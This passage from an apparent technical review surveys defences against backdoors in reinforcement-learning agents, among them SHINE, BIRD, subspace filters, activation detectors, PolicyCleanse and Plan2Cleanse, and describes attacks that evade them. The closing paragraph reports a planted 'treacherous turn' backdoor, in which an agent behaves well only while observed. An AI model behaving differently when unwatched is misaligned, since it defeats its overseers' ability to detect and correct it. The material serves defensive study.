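$$\hat\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\hat\pi) - C \max_{\hat s}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi\big), \qquad |\eta(\pi) - \eta(\hat\pi)| \;\le\; C \max_{s}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi\big)$$

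$L_\pi(\hat\pi)$ estimates the new policy's return from games played by the old one. If the policy doesn't change, the right side of the first inequality equals the old return, so a policy that maximises that side must do at least as well as the old one when triggers are present. The second inequality limits the change in clean play.

This guarantees only that the agent does no worse under attack, so the backdoor may still work. The first inequality would hold even if SHINE had found the wrong trigger. The proofs also use the largest divergence over all states, whereas the training limits the average. To apply the limit on clean play, SHINE has to identify clean states, which it does by checking for the reconstructed trigger.

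When the attacker put the trigger on every frame of Breakout, SHINE had no clean states and had to simulate them by masking out the trigger. The repaired agent's clean score was then 20.4, compared with 25.4 when some frames were clean.

In the main tests, SHINE raised the score under attack from −0.01 to 0.73 in Pong and from 108 to 833 in Space Invaders. The QMIX team's win rate in StarCraft rose from 19.6% to 99.1%. Performance without the trigger stayed the same or improved.

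Part of this gain came from ordinary retraining. When Yuan and colleagues trained the agents further in the environment with triggers, the Space Invaders score rose to 639 and the QMIX win rate to 82.6%, about three quarters of SHINE's improvement. In Pong, however, this barely helped and made play without the trigger much worse. In *BIRD*'s tests, further training in the clean environment had also barely helped, presumably because the agent never met the trigger there and so couldn't learn that it lowered the reward.

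SHINE doesn't detect whether an agent has a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues suggest applying it to any agent, and when they applied it to clean ones, average performance in the clean environment never fell by more than 5%. The drawback is that the attack has to succeed before the repair can begin. In Pong, 20 lost games and 180 won ones were enough for a repair nearly as good as the one based on 1,000 games, but 20 failures would be a lot for a car.

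For *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce SHINE's published performance on Atari games using the official code. They couldn't, even after exchanging several emails with SHINE's first author about the settings, and left SHINE out of their comparison. They don't report the scores they got, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

Two other teams had more success with SHINE. Yu, Yin and colleagues report that it raised the Breakout score under attack from 33 to 571, compared with 404 for BIRD. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, measured a Pong score of 20.9 after SHINE's repair (21 is perfect). The method can evidently work, but the published code may need a good deal of adjustment. It is also slow, taking Yuan and colleagues about 12 hours to find the trigger and 5 to retrain on one graphics card.

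### Removing the trigger without finding it

In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead clean each observation before the agent receives it, without looking for the trigger or changing the agent.

For example, if a screen has two pixels and the second is always black in clean play, every clean observation has the form $(x, 0)$. If an attacker lights up the second pixel, the agent might see $(0.7, 1)$. A filter that keeps only the kind of variation found in clean play removes the trigger by turning this back into $(0.7, 0)$.

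The defender records many clean observations of the screen and uses their covariance matrix to find the directions in which they vary most. These directions span the "safe subspace". If they form the columns of a matrix $U$, the filter replaces each observation $s$, measured from the clean average, with its projection $UU^{\top}s$. A white square in a corner that never changes in clean observations lies outside the safe subspace, so the projection removes it.

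Bharti and colleagues prove that the filtered agent's return comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum even when triggers appear, provided that the number of clean interactions is of the order of

$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions of a state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ alone is 100 million. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for planning an experiment.

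The proof also depends on where the trigger lies. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the same idea to control programs for mobile networks, states that the trigger must lie entirely in the directions perpendicular to the safe subspace and that the triggered observations must stay bounded in size. Under these conditions the filter can work with very little data. Recovery in the paper's experiments was still 100% with eight clean states.

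On Atari games, the results vary so much that the settings probably matter more than the idea. All of these tests used small patches:

| Breakout test | No defence, no trigger | Filtered, no trigger | Filtered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Guo and colleagues (*BIRD*) | 298 | 142 | 140 |
| Yu, Yin and colleagues | 445 | 212 | 221 |
| Chen and colleagues (*Plan2Cleanse*) | 22.9 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

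In the first two tests, the filter stopped the attack but roughly halved the agent's score even in clean games. Chen, Guo and colleagues suspect that it distorts clean observations. In the *Plan2Cleanse* test, which used shorter games, the filter did almost no harm and scored best of all the defences under attack. Yuan and colleagues tried several settings for the filter, and the best scored only 2.5, against 28.6 for SHINE. A defender can easily check for this damage by playing some clean games with the filter on.

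### Triggers that look like part of the game

An attacker who knows about the filter can choose a trigger that lies inside the safe subspace. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used a single missing brick in Breakout as such a trigger. Bricks disappear all the time in clean play, so a gap in the wall falls within the normal variation the filter allows. But the rules of the game can't produce the particular gap they chose, so the backdoor stays hidden until the attacker creates that gap.

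The filter removed the usual white square in their tests but left the missing brick in place, and the agent's score under attack didn't improve. Keeping more or fewer directions made little difference. The computation also took several days, longer than training the agent had. (Yu, Yin and colleagues needed a little over two hours, another sign of how much the settings matter.)

This result doesn't show that a normal-looking trigger would defeat every defence. Yuan and colleagues' StarCraft attacks also used triggers within the normal range of observations, and SHINE reconstructed them fairly accurately. A search based on lost reward doesn't require the trigger to look unusual.

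Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis looked for signs of the trigger in the network's neurons instead. The neurons that respond to a trigger may behave unusually even when the trigger, such as a missing brick, looks ordinary on the screen. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to get past a river of lava to reach a goal. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, which made the backdoored agent walk into the lava.

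To build their detector, they ran the agent through 10,000 clean episodes and recorded the activations of 64 neurons. For each neuron, they noted the range that contained all but the lowest 2% and highest 2% of values. During use, the detector counts the activations outside these ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many. The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without one.

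These figures are probably optimistic. They come from one backdoored agent in one environment. The researchers tried nine combinations of ranges with 80 alarm thresholds each and reported the best of the 720 versions. Choosing the best version requires examples of the trigger, which a defender doesn't have. An alarm also helps only if it comes before the agent reaches the lava and a person or backup system can take over.

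Guo and Huang's method also monitors the agent while it runs, without needing access to its neurons. It learns from clean games how the agent normally acts in different situations, and flags steps that don't fit. Unlike SHINE, it doesn't have to wait for an episode to end. Its average AUC for visual triggers was 0.856, so it often separates triggered steps from normal ones but would still make many mistakes.

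### Backdoors inserted after training

BIRD relies on a value function that learned from false rewards, but an attacker who tampers with a finished agent doesn't need them. Vyas, Caron and colleagues tested BIRD and SHINE on backdoors inserted directly into the weights of trained Atari agents and, for comparison, on ordinary *TrojDRL* backdoors. The table gives the average score after each repair.

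| Game | BIRD, ordinary backdoor | BIRD, inserted later | SHINE, ordinary backdoor | SHINE, inserted later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (−21 to 21) | 20.0 | −19.9 | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Breakout | 275 | 16.9 | 330 | 5.0 |
| Space Invaders | 548 | 263.5 | 545 | 190 |

Both repairs worked well on the ordinary backdoors and failed on the others, except for a partial recovery in Space Invaders. In Pong, the repaired agents lost almost every point.

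The honest value function probably explains BIRD's failure, though Vyas, Caron and colleagues didn't test this separately. It can't explain SHINE's failure, because SHINE doesn't use the agent's value function and should have had plenty of lost games to learn from. The researchers suggest that both methods focus too much on the observations, and recommend examining neuron activations instead. Their lava-world detector takes this approach, but they didn't run it on these backdoors.

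They also warn that if an attacker has tampered with the training software, a defender who retrains the agent with that software may put the backdoor back in. The defender should therefore get the software from a source independent of the agent's supplier before retraining.

The table compares the defences for visual triggers by what a defender has to have and what the defender gets.

| Defence | What the defender needs | What it finds | What it repairs |
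|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, adapted to agents | Weights, clean states, a list of actions | A small patch that forces one action | Retrains the agent, with poor results so far |
| BIRD | Weights, value network, clean environment | A patch that the agent overrates, and a verdict on the agent | Resets neurons and retrains; fails on backdoors inserted after training |
| SHINE | Weights, and recorded games that include successful attacks | The patch behind the lost games, but no verdict | Retrains the agent; fails on backdoors inserted after training |
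| Safe-subspace filter | Clean observations | Nothing | Removes unusual patches from observations; leaves the backdoor in the network |
| Activation detector | Access to the neurons, clean episodes | Episodes with unusual activations, including some with normal-looking triggers | Nothing; a person or backup system has to take over |

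## Finding triggers that unfold over time

A temporal trigger is spread over several time steps, so a defender has to search through sequences of events instead of changes to a single screen.

### Why one mask is not enough

Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern overwrite a single input. A defender could extend them over several consecutive inputs, which might work if the agent doesn't influence what it observes. For example, Yu and colleagues attacked a cloud-computing scheduler whose decisions don't change which jobs arrive. One of their triggers sets conditions on four consecutive readings, including that the second must exceed the third by more than 0.4. The readings 0.42, 0.47, 0.05 and 0.17 activate the backdoor, but the same numbers in ascending order don't. A mask over four readings could capture that order.

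In a contest between two agents, each agent's moves affect what the other does next. Suppose a defender records thirty frames of a sumo match and edits them so that the opponent stands still. The suspect agent would have reacted to a motionless opponent within the first few frames, so the later frames don't show how the match would have gone. To learn what the agent does after its opponent has stood still for thirty steps, the defender has to run the match with an opponent that does so.

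The harm may also come later than the trigger. Neural Cleanse stamps an input and checks the network's answer to that same input. In the scheduler attack, the attacker trains the agent with the reward $r$ replaced by $1-r$ for a chosen number of steps after each trigger, so the agent learns to keep making bad assignments for that many steps. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues limited the trigger and the harm to at most ten steps each, because the agent's memory of earlier readings fades.

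There are too many possible sequences to check one by one. If an opponent has three possible moves at each step, there are 3 candidates for a one-step trigger, $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ for ten steps and about 847 billion for 25 steps. The humanoid bodies in the contests described below have 17 joints. Even if each joint had only two settings, there would be $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ possible moves per step and about $1.5 \times 10^{51}$ sequences of ten steps. A search can therefore succeed only if some of its failed attempts provide information about which sequences to try next.

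### Backdoors that an opponent can set off

BackdooRL, the attack that an opponent sets off by standing still, gives the victim a recurrent network, which passes a summary of earlier observations from each step to the next. Because this memory fades, Wang and colleagues wanted the victim to lose quickly. Doing nothing can be a slow way to lose, since a motionless body may block the other agent's path to the finish line. They therefore trained the losing policy to maximise

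$$\sum_t \gamma^t \,(c - R_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the game's normal reward and $c$ is a negative constant, a penalty for every step the agent survives. The resulting policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing.

Shifting to the left or bending the left arm also worked as a trigger. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) gives the opponent a small extra network that decides when to show the trigger. Training rewards this network for the opponent's gains and penalises it for every step spent on trigger moves. Any opponent that knows about the backdoor can use such a network, so a defender can't assume the trigger comes at the start of a game.

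Further training on ordinary games did little against BackdooRL. After 1,000 such games, the victims' win rate under attack rose by 7 to 15 percentage points in three contests and fell by 5 in the fourth. Another 500 rounds of training on the same data changed the win rate by less than one point. As with BadNets classifiers, the defender first has to find something that activates the backdoor.

### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to find the trigger

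*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method for this problem. The method trains a new opponent solely to make the suspect agent do badly. If a short series of moves causes the agent's performance to collapse, the opponent should learn those moves.

1. Stop the suspect agent from learning, and fix the random seed that determines the starting conditions of the game.
2. Let the new opponent play for $N$ steps, 10 against humanoid bodies and 40 against four-legged ones (called ants). At each step, it earns the negative of the suspect agent's reward.
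3. Make the opponent stand aside for 50 steps, and add up the suspect agent's losses during that time.
4. Give the opponent a bonus of 1,000 if those losses are abnormal, and a penalty of 1,000 if they aren't.
5. Update the opponent with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and play again.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with other random seeds. If any of the trained opponents finds a trigger, declare the agent backdoored.

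The opponent therefore maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} -\gamma^t R_t \;+\; \gamma^N R_{\text{end}}$$

where $R_t$ is the suspect agent's reward and $R_{\text{end}}$ is the final bonus or penalty. The 50-step pause gives the harm time to show. It also helps distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary defeat, since an opponent that has stopped playing can't be winning by skill.

For humanoid bodies, an abnormal loss means that the agent falls over. Ants rarely give such a clear sign, so Guo and colleagues use the median rule from Neural Cleanse. They run the agent 500 times against a passive opponent, record its losses $L$, and set the threshold at

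$$T = \operatorname{median}(L) + 4 \cdot 1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}(L)$$

For example, if the median loss is 100 and the MAD is 10, the threshold is about 159. The comparison uses 500 numbers, so it avoids the problem Neural Cleanse has with agents that have only a few actions. Requiring an anomaly index of 4 is also much stricter than Neural Cleanse's 2. In a normal distribution, only about one value in 30,000 is far enough above the centre to reach 4.

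Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each of four contests. With enough seeds, the method classified all of them correctly. In three of the contests, one seed was enough to detect about 80% of the backdoored agents, and three seeds were enough to detect them all.

Detection was harder when the backdoor made the victim move randomly or stand still instead of losing on purpose. The lowest success rates were 11.6% of seeds for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. At 11.6%, a defender would need to try about 25 seeds for a 95% chance of at least one success, if seeds succeed independently. A full run takes around six hours on one graphics card, but the method usually finds a trigger in less than half that time.

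In sumo, the backdoored humanoids were so fragile that even an untrained opponent's moves could make them fail. The method's good results in sumo are therefore weak evidence that it can find a specific trigger.

To repair an agent, Guo and colleagues go back to the games in which it collapsed. At each step they search for the action that would have earned the highest return from there and replace the agent's action with it. They then train the agent to imitate these corrected games and some ordinary ones. The reward thus supplies the correct answers that Neural Cleanse's unlearning lacks when applied to agents. The repaired agents won more often under attack than agents retrained only on ordinary games, by at least 3% in every contest. The repair takes about two hours and, unlike the search for a trigger, requires access to the agent's weights.

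### Plan2Cleanse: searching a tree of moves

Chen and colleagues search for the trigger without training an opponent. Their method, Plan2Cleanse, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning technique also used in programs that play board games. The search builds a tree of possible futures in which each node is a state of the game and each branch is a move by the opponent. A branch gets a high score if the suspect agent loses reward after it, and the search spends most of its effort on high-scoring branches.

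1. Start from the current state and follow the tree to a state that the search hasn't explored further.
2. Choose a new move for the opponent there, sometimes completely at random and otherwise near the best move found so far.
3. Play that move in a simulator, let the suspect agent respond, and continue to a set depth to see how much reward it loses.
4. Use the result to update the scores of the moves that led there.
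5. When the budget runs out, replay the sequences with the highest scores and keep those that reliably cause the harm.

The second stage needs a definition of "near", because the opponent's moves are continuous. Chen and colleagues assign every possible move to the closest move already tried, which divides the space of moves into regions called Voronoi cells. Suppose a move is a single number between −1 and 1, and the search has tried −0.6, 0.1 and 0.8. The borders lie halfway between neighbouring moves, at −0.25 and 0.45. If 0.1 has the highest score, the search draws the next move from between −0.25 and 0.45. The new move divides that range further, so the search becomes finer where the agent does badly.

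The fourth stage updates the scores by the rule

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t^{-} + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

where $a_t$ is the opponent's move in state $s_t$ and $r_t^{-}$ is the negative of the suspect agent's reward. A move is worth as much as its best known continuation. Suppose that a move has 100 continuations, of which one completes the trigger and scores 50 while the others score 0. With an average, the move would get a score of 0.5 and the search would probably abandon it. With the maximum, it gets 50 (ignoring the discount). But a single lucky result can also raise the maximum, so the replay in the last stage is important.

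The criterion for a trigger depends on the task. For humanoids, a trigger has to make the agent fall over. For ants, Chen and colleagues use the median rule again, with an index of 4, but they compare the loss with the losses after 500 random sequences of moves instead of 500 runs against a passive opponent. They also test a simulated mobile-phone network in which an agent assigns phones to base stations and sets their power. The attacker controls one phone and sends a crafted series of signal measurements. The series counts as a trigger if it cuts off another phone that previously had a stable signal.

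### How often the searches succeed

Chen and colleagues trained ten backdoored agents for each task and gave every method up to 1,000 episodes per search. The table shows the share of searches, each with its own random seed, that found at least one valid trigger. The three network versions differ in how often the trigger activates the backdoor.

| Task | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
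|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid race | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Ant race | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Network, backdoor reacts often | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Network, reacts sometimes | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Network, reacts rarely | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

Plan2Cleanse did much better than PolicyCleanse in four of the five tasks and about as well in the other. This is partly because it is faster. In its original tests on the humanoid race, PolicyCleanse reached about 80%, but with 3,000 episodes. Per trigger found, Plan2Cleanse needed 46 steps of simulated play in the humanoid race, while PolicyCleanse needed 765. In the ant race, Plan2Cleanse needed 384 and PolicyCleanse needed 1,296.

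These rates are for single searches, but a defender can run several. If searches succeed independently, three runs with a success rate of 0.735 would find a trigger 98% of the time, while three with a rate of 0.121 would find one only 32% of the time. But triggers were harder to find in some of the backdoored agents, and repeated searches help less with those agents.

In the ant race, random moves did almost as well as PolicyCleanse's trained opponent. Chen and colleagues suggest that ants can move in relatively few ways, so random play sometimes sets off the backdoor by accident. If so, many different sequences must activate it, and the ant race is a poor test of whether a method can find a rare trigger. The humanoid race is a better test, because random moves succeeded only 3% of the time.

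### Replanning instead of retraining

After finding the triggers, Plan2Cleanse monitors the opponent during play without changing the agent's weights. If the opponent's move falls in a region that the search marked as dangerous, the method pauses the agent and plans a replacement for its next action. It simulates the agent's own choice and many slightly altered versions of it for a few steps, then takes the action with the highest estimated return. Otherwise, the agent plays as usual.

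| Win rate under attack | Humanoid race | Ant race |
|---|---|---|
| After PolicyCleanse | 39.7% | 40.3% |
| With Plan2Cleanse | 53.3% | 31.3% |

In the humanoid race, the untreated agent won 34.7% of games under attack. A clean agent facing the same moves won 47.0%, and the backdoored agent with Plan2Cleanse won more often than that. Removing the backdoor can't alone explain why it did better than a clean agent, so some of the improvement must come from the planning, which would probably help any agent. Testing a clean agent with the same planner would have shown how much. In the ant race, retraining did nine points better than replanning. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the task's fast dynamics and to trigger effects that are subtler and more spread out.

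Replanning also requires more simulation every time it intervenes. In both races, replacing one action takes about 2,000 simulation steps (500 trial runs of four steps each). PolicyCleanse's entire repair used 50,000 state-action pairs, about as much simulated experience as 25 interventions. An attacker who shows the trigger often could force the defence to use a lot of computation.

The phone network is a more favourable case because fifty simulation steps are enough. A decision takes 26 milliseconds on average, and the time allowed ranges from 10 milliseconds to one second. Under attack, average data rates stayed above 11.5 gigabytes per second even for the two less reactive backdoors, compared with 12.1 for a clean controller.

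### An occlusion test for patches

Plan2Cleanse also has a version for patch triggers in Atari games, where the search is only one step deep. Like SHINE, it starts from frames that may already contain the trigger. It divides the screen into 49 cells of 12 by 12 pixels. For each frame, it fills in one cell at a time from the surrounding pixels and checks whether the agent's action changes. If the action changes for exactly one cell, that cell gets a vote. After many frames, the cell with the most votes is the suspected location of the patch.

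Chen and colleagues ran this on 1,000 frames per agent, with a 4-by-4 patch in about a tenth of them. The correct cell received 60 of 64 votes for a checkerboard patch, 44 of 62 for a patch shaped like an equals sign, 35 of 50 for a cross and 14 of 15 for a plain square. Replanning guided by this location restored most of the score in Pong, where Neural Cleanse's repair had no measurable effect on the trigger.

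The evidence from clean agents is weaker. On one clean agent, 18 frames produced a vote, and the leading cell got 9 of them. Chen and colleagues cleared the agent because 9 is no more than half of 18 and less than 1% of all frames. But their stated rule accepts any cell with more votes than every other, so the clean agent would fail unless a second cell also got 9. The plain square got only five more votes than the clean agent's leading cell, so a defender should collect many more than 1,000 frames before deciding. The test also needs frames in which the trigger appears, and it could miss a patch that straddles two cells.

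### Simulators and rewards

Both methods need an environment in which the defender can play thousands of episodes. Chen and colleagues say that developers of robots, vehicles and phone networks already test their systems in simulators, and that replanning can tolerate moderate simulator errors because it looks only a few steps ahead and compares actions with one another. This is plausible for replanning, but the search for triggers looks up to 60 steps ahead, over which small errors can build up. Chen and colleagues tested noisy rewards, which hardly affected detection and caused no false alarms in 100,000 episodes, but they didn't test a simulator that gets the physics slightly wrong.

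Both searches also look for lost reward, so they may miss harm that the reward doesn't measure. For example, a delivery robot might respond to a trigger by filming a house on its way and still deliver every parcel on time. Chen and colleagues answer that the defender can search for other signs of harm instead, as they did with falls, but the defender then has to guess what the attacker wanted. The reward doesn't need to be detailed, however. Almost every search still found a trigger when the agents received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of each race.

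An attacker can also try to escape detection by making the harm slower. Guo and colleagues built such an attack against their own method by adjusting how slowly the losing policy lost reward. After 10 to 13 attempts per contest, the attack escaped detection in all four contests. But the victims took 14% to 59% longer to lose, and the attack became at least 19.6% less effective. In three of the contests, the victims lost hardly more often than agents that had seen no trigger. Guo and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have little reason to use this approach. However, they tested only one agent per contest and used a network whose memory fades quickly. An agent with a longer memory might still lose reliably even when the harm is slow.

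### Triggers that only work exactly

This kind of search can't try every sequence, so it may miss a rare trigger. Chen and colleagues accept this and recommend running the search with several seeds. They also argue that the reward guides the search towards sequences that do damage, which makes it more likely to succeed than random guessing.

That argument holds only if a partial or approximate trigger already does some damage. If a backdoor required 25 exact moves and nothing happened until the last one, a tree search would have no more information to guide it than random play.

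The backdoored agents in these tests had learned to respond to more than the attacker's exact trigger, as had the classifiers in Neural Cleanse's tests. Chen and colleagues measured how far the triggers they found were from the attacker's, step by step. The found triggers were only about 20% to 30% closer to the attacker's than ordinary behaviour was, yet they still set off the backdoor.

Attackers can, however, make a backdoor less responsive to patterns that only resemble its trigger. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that their backdoored agents often misbehaved when they saw such patterns. They then added training episodes in which a few parts of the trigger were wrong and the reward favoured normal behaviour, which reduced the false activations. This training would also remove many of the partial successes that a search needs, although neither PolicyCleanse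 nor Plan2Cleanse has been tested on agents trained this way.

### A planted trigger or an ordinary weakness

A search for moves that defeat an agent, such as a sequence that makes a humanoid fall over, may find an ordinary weakness rather than a backdoor. Ashcraft and colleagues note earlier work in which one agent's behaviour alone made another perform badly, with no backdoor involved.

Guo and colleagues reply that their method found no triggers in any clean agent, and that most of the triggers it found in backdoored agents were more like the attacker's than like normal moves. Chen and colleagues also ran their full search on clean agents in every environment and found nothing. Both results suggest that ordinary weaknesses are rarer or harder to find than these backdoors. But a method that wrongly flags 6% of clean agents would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of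 the 50 in each contest.

The clean and backdoored agents in *PolicyCleanse* also differed in design. In three of the four contests, the clean agents had no memory, while all the backdoored agents had recurrent networks. An agent without memory can recover as soon as the opponent stands aside, because nothing from the earlier steps remains to disturb it. An agent with memory might take longer to recover even without a backdoor. The test may therefore have detected this difference as well as the backdoor. In sumo, the clean agents did have memory, but the backdoored ones failed so easily that the comparison was not very demanding.

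### Agents that have to remember

Memory also causes a practical problem for tree search. Chen and colleagues treat the agent's behaviour as a function of the current state, which includes whether the trigger has already occurred. A recurrent network stores that information in its internal memory. The search repeatedly returns to earlier states, so it has to restore the memory as well as the game. A defender who can only send observations to the agent and read its actions may be unable to restore the memory, and would then have to replay the game from the start for every new branch.

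The TrojAI programme's rounds for reinforcement learning included agents that need memory to do their task. Simple networks without memory can solve the first tasks, which were two versions of LavaWorld, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* supplied agents for the first version in July 2023, and NIST added a version with randomly placed lava squares in August.

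Reese and colleagues describe a third task, Colorful Memory, as a possible extra challenge for detectors. The agent starts in a room that contains either a key or a ball. It then walks down a corridor with a key and a ball at the end, and has to turn towards the object it saw at the start. The walls have random colours, and a particular arrangement of colours is the trigger. A backdoored agent that has seen this arrangement goes to the wrong object. In one version the trigger is on the wall of the first room, so the agent has to remember it while walking down the corridor.

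The trigger can be very specific. Nine wall squares at the far end, each in one of six colours, allow $6^9 = 10{,}077{,}696$ arrangements. Three more squares in the first room raise this to about 2.2 billion. All of these arrangements can also occur in normal episodes, so no single colour or square looks suspicious.

Ashcraft and colleagues trained many such agents and selected 24 clean and 24 backdoored ones that did their tasks perfectly. The backdoored agents always chose the right object without the trigger and the wrong one with it. Training took hundreds of millions of frames, so these backdoors are possible to plant but take a lot of computation. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse would need some changes to search for such backdoors, because the defender would have to vary wall colours instead of an opponent's moves.

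A fourth task uses movement as the trigger. A wheeled robot drives to a green target and avoids a red obstacle while several cubes wander around it. If two cubes stay in positions on either side of the robot, the robot heads for the obstacle instead. The cubes may pass through those positions by chance but are unlikely to stay there for long. Positions and actions are continuous, so the number of possible triggers is practically infinite. The defender could treat the cubes as the opponent and search over their movements, but would have to control several cubes at once.

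Reese and colleagues also tried to produce a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well only as long as its overseers can stop it. They gave agents rewards that favoured this behaviour and used a signal in the environment to represent the observer. No agent developed the behaviour through ordinary training, but it was easy to plant by poisoning the training or by imitation. The trigger in such a backdoor is a sign that nobody is watching, so a defender would have to include unobserved play among the situations searched.
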